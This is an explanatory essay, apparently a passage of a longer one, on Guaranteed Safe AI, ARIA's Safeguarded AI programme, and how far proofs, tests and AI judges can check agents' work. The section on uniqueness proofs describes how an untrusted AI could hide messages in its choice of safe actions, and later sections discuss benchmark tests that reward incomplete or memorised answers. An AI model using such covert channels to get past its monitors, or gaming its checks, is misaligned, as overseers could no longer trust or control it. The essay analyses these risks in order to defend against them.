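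Some critics favour much of this design but not the claims that accompany it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative". They recommend surrounding AI components with several layers of simpler guards, some of them conventionally engineered. The main difficulty is that a guard may itself need AI to perceive its surroundings, as in a self-driving car, whereas the town's gatekeeper can read a meter.

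Hatfield-Dodds also approves of run-time monitoring, but he argues that a real guarantee would make it unnecessary. That is a little unfair, because the guarantee always depended on the model being accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. But he has a point about the name "guaranteed safe", which leaves out that condition.

The town's proof takes only a few lines of arithmetic because the example has one power line and three sources of power. Ammann writes in the 2026 thesis that finding a direct proof of stability may not be tractable for a neural network that controls a real grid. She suggests using *neural certificates* instead, which are learned versions of an older tool called the *Lyapunov function*. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step.

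For example, let *x* be the difference between the grid's frequency and its target of 50 hertz, and suppose the controller halves *x* every second. If V(*x*) = *x*², then V falls each second to (*x*/2)² = *x*²/4, a quarter of its previous value. The frequency therefore settles at the target, and we can show this without calculating its whole future path.

For a real grid, a second neural network could learn V. A verifier must then confirm that V falls from every state in the relevant range, which again means checking a neural network on all possible inputs. The result also depends on a model of how the grid responds to the controller.

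### An agent that talks to people

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself be a general AI system. They instead propose *nondeterminism*, where the model contains a set of things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

This works very well at the refund desk, where the monitor blocks wrongful refunds no matter what customers type. Nobody has to understand the customers, because wrongful refunds can be issued only through the payment tool.

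An agent that gives personal advice can cause harm through what people do after reading the advice. Suppose the specification is that no reader loses their savings because of the agent's messages. If the world model allows any reaction to any message, it includes a reader who gives her savings to a stranger after learning her flight time, so the verifier has to reject every message. For the verifier to approve any message, the designer must remove some reactions from the model, and each removal is a claim about human psychology. The designer can safely claim that learning a flight time will not make people give away their savings, but nobody has a basis for similar claims about weeks of conversation with a system that may understand its readers better than the designer does.

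Ammann wrote that Guaranteed Safe AI is meant for systems that may be too dangerous to interact with directly, partly because they could model and exploit human psychology. In the same essay, she wrote that it is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is too open a domain. These statements are compatible if the AI never talks freely to people and the gatekeeper passes on only outputs that it can check, such as a setting for a hydro plant. One critic asked Ammann how she would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting it. The critic anticipated the answer that the AI's outputs would be restricted in this way, and asked how much valuable work the restriction would leave.

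Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but near-future general AI to argue that they are necessary. He conceded that the two arguments often come from different people. Ammann makes both, though she is open about the limits. She names electrical grids and supply chains as good applications, and expects broad coverage to come from many narrow systems, each with its own model and specification.

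Hatfield-Dodds sees two problems with relying on narrow tools in place of general AI. He does not expect explicitly written software to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned systems for them. Anyone can also turn a tool into an agent by writing a short loop that repeatedly queries it for the next action and carries that action out. A gatekeeper prevents this only if it controls every route to the AI.

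### Proofs of uniqueness

Even if every action is safe, an untrusted AI could send a hidden message through which actions it chooses. In the town, any whole number of megawatts from 10 to 40 keeps the line within its limit, which gives the AI 31 settings to choose from. Each choice can carry almost 5 bits of information (log₂ 31). If the AI chooses once a minute, it can send anyone who can read the plant's output about 7,100 bits a day, enough for about 890 characters of text.

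Ammann proposes that the gatekeeper demand a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct:

Correct(*x*) ∧ ∀*y* (Correct(*y*) → *y* = *x*)

The AI can then give the one correct answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit per question. The town can do this by changing the task from "choose a safe setting" to "choose the lowest safe setting". The only correct answer is 10 MW, because at 9 MW the line might have to carry 111 MW.

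Such a proof limits hidden messages but does not make the specification right.

Most open-ended tasks have many good solutions. If a thousand trips would suit the mother's birthday, the choice of one can carry about 10 bits of information, and the wording of the itinerary can carry far more. The child could force a unique answer by asking for the cheapest trip and breaking ties alphabetically, but would get a cheap trip instead of a good one. Asking for the best trip would not help, because nobody has a formal ranking of trips by how much the mother would enjoy them. Even proving that a trip is the cheapest would require a complete list of the alternatives.

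Ammann suggests that designers could instead limit how much information the choice can carry. A limit of 10 bits would let the agent choose from about a thousand fixed itineraries, but would be too small for it to write the child an ordinary e-mail.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme first directed by Dalrymple. Its original aim, according to Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, was to build a gatekeeper that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme sought safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on methods for safety-critical uses.

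The programme changed course that November. Dalrymple had cancelled a competition for machine-learning funds shortly before applications closed, and he explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities without a specialised project. He also thought the competition would probably have ended with no successful team.

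Ammann set out the new plan in May 2026. The £18 million intended for machine learning went to tools that people and AI agents can use to write and check models, specifications and proofs. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. The plan still includes energy, transport and medical devices once the tools mature, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

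ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, though it let the first-round projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says it dropped the round because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. That hypothesis mattered because a gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get an equally dangerous model without one.

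ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting applications, Ammann (2026) promised that an independent team would attack what the projects produced in every eight-week cycle. She also wrote that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

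These decisions moved the programme towards work that its critics already supported. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, and Dickson expected verification to remain valuable for code. Models and specifications are also easiest to write for software, because people designed the machines that run it.

But the change is weak evidence about whether guarantees for physical systems are possible. ARIA gave speed, urgency and access to AI as its reasons, and did not cite a failed attempt to guarantee the safety of a grid. By cancelling the second round, it also gave up an opportunity to test whether such guarantees are possible.

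The clearest demonstrations since then have been in software. According to Ammann's letter, the Lean FRO used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that requirement. Google DeepMind's proof about Signal's code was a much larger result of the same kind.

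Both results fit the original proposal better than one might expect. One of the examples Dalrymple and colleagues give is translating programs from one language to another, where the world model consists of the permitted inputs and the attacker's powers. For Signal, the model described the processor and what an attacker can do. Neither result required modelling a reservoir, a human cell or a person reading advice.

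One of ARIA's first-round projects is closer to the disputed cases. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA says they are now working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems that would reduce costs and deliver more medicines on time.

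## How much of a general agent's work can be checked

Ammann expects safety guarantees to spread through many narrow applications. How much of a general-purpose agent's work they could cover depends on the kind of check each task allows. Most tasks allow some check, even when a proof is impossible.

| Strongest check | Example | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| proof | no refund before identification | the rule holds in every run that the model allows |
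| comparison with a known answer | the final database in *τ-bench* | this result matches the recorded one |
| tests | a repair to a program | the program worked on the inputs somebody tried |
| written criteria and a judge | a legal memo that must contain certain facts | the judge thought the memo contained them |
| human judgement alone | a design for a ring | somebody found it acceptable |

Comparing a single result with a known answer is as conclusive as a proof, but it requires already having the answer, and people seldom ask an agent for answers they already have. Comparison is therefore most useful for training and testing AI systems. It can also reject correct answers. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, note that a simple rule may treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different.

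A proof is easier to check than to find, but for some tasks an answer is harder to check than to write. Anyone can write in a minute that a certain diet prevents heart disease, but checking the claim takes years of trials.

### Training on automatic checks

Developers also use automatic checks as rewards when they train language models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, made the method widely known. It works roughly as follows:

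1. The developer collects problems that a program can grade. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known one. In programming, it runs tests.
2. The model writes several answers to one problem, reasoning at length before each.
3. The program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average, and less likely to produce the others.

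Suppose two answers out of eight pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. DeepSeek's algorithm subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A correct answer reached by a bad argument gets the full reward, because the program checks only the answer.

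Mathematics and programming suit this method because they have large collections of problems with known answers or tests, and grading takes almost no effort. With 100,000 problems and eight answers to each, there are 800,000 answers to grade. If the problems were requests to plan a birthday trip, and a person needed ten minutes to assess each plan, grading would take about 67 years of full-time work.

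METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, warns in its *Research Update* (2025) that such training might make AI systems better at work that a program can grade than at other work. People who look only at automatically graded benchmarks would then overestimate how useful the systems are.

### Scoring criteria and learned judges

To train a model on other tasks, developers can replace the grading program with a list of criteria and a language model that applies them. For the birthday trip, the list might give three points for a rest every afternoon, two for a garden she has mentioned and one for a clear itinerary. The total becomes the reward. Developers can also train a judge model on examples that people have marked as good or bad.

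Examples for training a judge are expensive if people have to mark every step of an argument. Venktesh and colleagues describe a common shortcut, which counts a step as correct if a language model can reach the right final answer from it within a fixed number of attempts. But a wrong step may pass this test because the model can ignore it and still reach the right answer. A trained judge can also learn to reward features that don't make an answer better.

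These methods cover far more tasks, but they lack the guarantee that a sound proof checker provides. A learned judge makes mistakes, and training against it also favours the wrong answers it accepts.

The Remote Labor Index shows how large those mistakes can be. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and human evaluators decide whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the evaluators with an AI agent that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. The researchers adjusted this judge until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as people had. They then tried it on two newer ones:

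| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People had rejected at least about 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that the judge accepted, and the share would be higher if the judge also rejected some work that people accepted. An agent trained to satisfy this judge would have earned most of its rewards for work that a client would refuse.

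The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's failure to the skills that judging requires. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and provide a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and look around, which current agents do badly. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help researchers compare them.

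### Faulty tests

A program's tests give the same result every time, but somebody has to write them. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known programming benchmark, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI model gets a description of a fault, along with the code from before it was repaired, and has to fix it. Hidden tests, written for the original repair by a human programmer, check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

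OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each, and 59.4% turned out to have serious faults:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair fails if it gives the function another name.
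- In 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. In one case the original repair had fixed three faults, but the description mentions only one.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The auditors chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the share of faulty problems is probably lower across the whole benchmark. It is still at least 16%, because the 82 faulty problems make up that much of the benchmark.

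A pass had also become less informative. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's later release notes that the hidden tests required but the description did not. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

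OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which may be too low if the filter missed some.

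Some of these tests were too weak, so an incomplete repair could pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers named most often, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents. The best reported score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be due to weak tests, and others to lucky guesses or memory. Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

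Tests used in training probably have similar faults when they come from the same kind of project. A test that requires a name the task doesn't mention rewards a model for guessing it, and a weak test rewards a model for stopping before the work is finished.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Even good tests check only part of what people want from a program. In a 2025 study, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that the projects could have used without changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do the main job correctly. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need an average of 26 minutes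 to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a human developer.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study with better judges, four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

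Some of the rejected changes were only untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the fault. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after a review. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The 68% acceptance rate is also a reason to be cautious about human judgement, since experienced maintainers rejected almost a third of the code that their own projects had adopted.

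METR and OpenAI asked different questions about whether tests are too strict, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. METR asked whether particular AI repairs that had failed the tests were any good. It showed them to the maintainers, who found a valid one for only one issue out of 27. OpenAI asked whether the tests would reject at least one correct repair, and looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing.

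### Professional work judged by people

Outside programming, few tasks come with tests. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the Remote Labor Index with two other collections of professional tasks. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, and Mercor's APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| Benchmark | Average human time | Method of grading | Best score |
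|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | an AI judge checks a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| GDPval | 7 hours | experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | 74% wins or ties (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | evaluators compare the AI's work with a freelancer's | 41.3% (November 2026) |

Written criteria work best for tasks that depend mainly on facts. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent must determine whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. An expert can list the facts a good answer must contain, and Brand and Burnham consider it reasonable to have an AI judge check for them.

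A program could check only part of a typical GDPval task. In one, an account manager has to send a customer a quote for medical equipment. A program could check the total against the price list, but an expert has to decide whether the quote should go to the customer. For a Remote Labor Index project such as redesigning an engagement ring around a different stone, hardly any requirements can be written down beyond the brief, so evaluators judge the AI's design by comparing it with the jeweller's.

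All three benchmarks probably make work look easier to check than it usually is. Each task comes with fixed instructions, and the agent never talks to a client who changes her mind. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files the task needs.

AI systems have nevertheless improved quickly at work that only people can judge. The best score on GDPval was 47% at its launch in September 2025, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by 10 November 2026, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

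The work that agents do well is not the work that is easy to check. Welingelichte Kringen, a Dutch news site, lists sound effects, logos, advertisements and reports among agents' strengths, but nobody can prove that a logo is good. Agents often fail at programming, and at projects with many files that have to agree, such as a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side. A program could check whether a wall is in the same place in every drawing of the house.

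A much broader study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), also found little sign that progress comes in narrow bursts. It collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and found mostly gradual improvement across many kinds of task at once. Progress has therefore not been confined to mathematics and code, though METR may be right that training on automatic rewards gives them an advantage. If this broad progress continues, people will give agents more work for which no automatic check exists. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend more of their time checking what AI systems produce.

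### The share of work that could be proved

One critic asked Ammann how much valuable work powerful AI systems could still do if people used them only where a verifier could prove each solution correct and unique. Nobody appears to have published an estimate. The benchmark scores don't provide one, because 41.3% is the share of projects that an agent completed acceptably, and none of the projects involved a proof.

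An economist could estimate the share of work that can be checked by dividing jobs into tasks, deciding which tasks have a complete formal specification, and weighting them by wages. The result would depend mostly on how the economist counted mixed tasks like the medical quote. The quote's total has one correct value, which a program can prove from the order and the price list, but there is no single correct choice of equipment to recommend or way to word the letter. The share is probably very small outside mathematics, software and routine record-keeping if every element of a task must be provable. It includes most office work if one provable element is enough, since nearly every document has a date or a sum in it.

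Requiring a unique solution would lower the share further, since many different settings would suit the new stone in the engagement ring.

### The birthday trip in parts

The mother's birthday trip includes every kind of check.

| Part of the trip | Strongest check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the total is at most €2,000 | proof, from the listed prices | the hotel adds a tax on arrival |
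| the name on the ticket is hers | comparison with her passport | the passport has expired |
| the hotel's booking page works | a test booking, cancelled afterwards | the page fails on the day |
| the days are gentle enough for her knee | criteria and a judge | the judge underestimates a hill |
| she enjoys it | her own judgement, afterwards | she is being polite |

Parts of a task that a program can check can sometimes be combined into a larger proof. Suppose a traveler's flight is scheduled to land by 21:00, the transfer takes at most 90 minutes, and the hotel's reception closes at 23:00. It follows from these facts that she can reach the hotel by 22:30 and check in. But this works only if the model includes the closing time. Otherwise, a cheaper flight that lands at 22:15 passes every check on flights and the hotel passes every check on hotels, even though she could arrive as late as 23:45,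 after reception has closed. A trip with 12 bookings has 66 pairs that might conflict in a similar way.

Other faults can be found only by looking at the complete itinerary. A judge who sees one day at a time might approve each of four museum visits as gentle, although four in a row would exhaust the traveler.

Even if the parts never interfere with each other, the proved ones can do only so much for the whole. Let *qᵢ* be the probability that part *i* is wrong. Whether or not the errors are independent, the probability that every part is right lies between

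1 − (*q₁* + *q₂* + … + *qₙ*) and 1 − (the largest *qᵢ*)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the hotel is unsuitable, a 10% chance that the days are too strenuous and a 30% chance that she does not enjoy herself. If the budget, connections and name are certain to be right, the chance that everything is right is between 55% and 70%. If each of those three had a 5% chance of being wrong, the range would be 40% to 70%. Proving those three right therefore raises the lower limit and gives the child fewer things to check, but no proof about the budget can raise the upper limit.

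METR's 2025 study found a similar pattern in software. All 15 attempts its staff reviewed had at least three of five kinds of fault. Many of the faults were easy to fix individually, but a project can use a change only when all of them are fixed. *The Specification Spectrum* adds that a verified program core has to exchange data with databases and other unverified components. In the trip example, the proof about the budget uses prices from a website, which may be out of date.

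### The case for a proved core

Some work that can now only be judged may soon be provable. Nobody used to write a formal model of a holiday, because it would have been too expensive. An agent could soon do it in minutes by collecting the airline's rules, the reception's hours and the gradients of the streets, and a solver could then search all 66 pairs of bookings for conflicts. AI agents have already written a formal description of a whole processor instruction set for the Signal proof. AI systems can also help repair weaker checks. OpenAI used agents to find faults in SWE-bench Pro's tests, and the engineers' labels overlapped with 74% of the categories that the agents had flagged.

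Checks that don't guarantee correctness can still be useful. The Center for AI Safety had a second agent criticise each piece of freelance work so that the first agent could revise it, and reports that the results improved. METR writes that if language-model judges can give useful rewards for work that is hard to measure, the gap between code that passes tests and code that people accept is less likely to last.

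The strongest argument for a proved core is that the share of possible damage it covers may matter more than the share of tasks. For the birthday trip, a monitor could enforce three rules: the agent spends no more than €2,000, sends the passport number only to the airline and the hotel, and does not contact the mother's friends until the child agrees. These rules apply to only a few of the agent's actions, but those include most of the irreversible ones. A mistake in the rest of the plan might spoil one of her evenings with a dull restaurant. On this view, an airline or a family can reasonably use an agent whose work is mostly unproved, as long as the proofs cover its access to money and private information.

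This argument is persuasive for harm an agent does through its tools. Faster formalisation helps less with the rest of the problem, because it does not supply facts nobody has recorded or a definition of a good birthday.

Some serious harm also falls outside the core. If the mother injures her knee again on a steep staircase, the harm is harder to undo than a wrong payment, but the only tool call involved was an ordinary hotel booking. A monitor could require the agent to get written confirmation of step-free access before it books. It could not check whether that confirmation was true, and the person who answered the e-mail might have forgotten the three steps down to the breakfast room.
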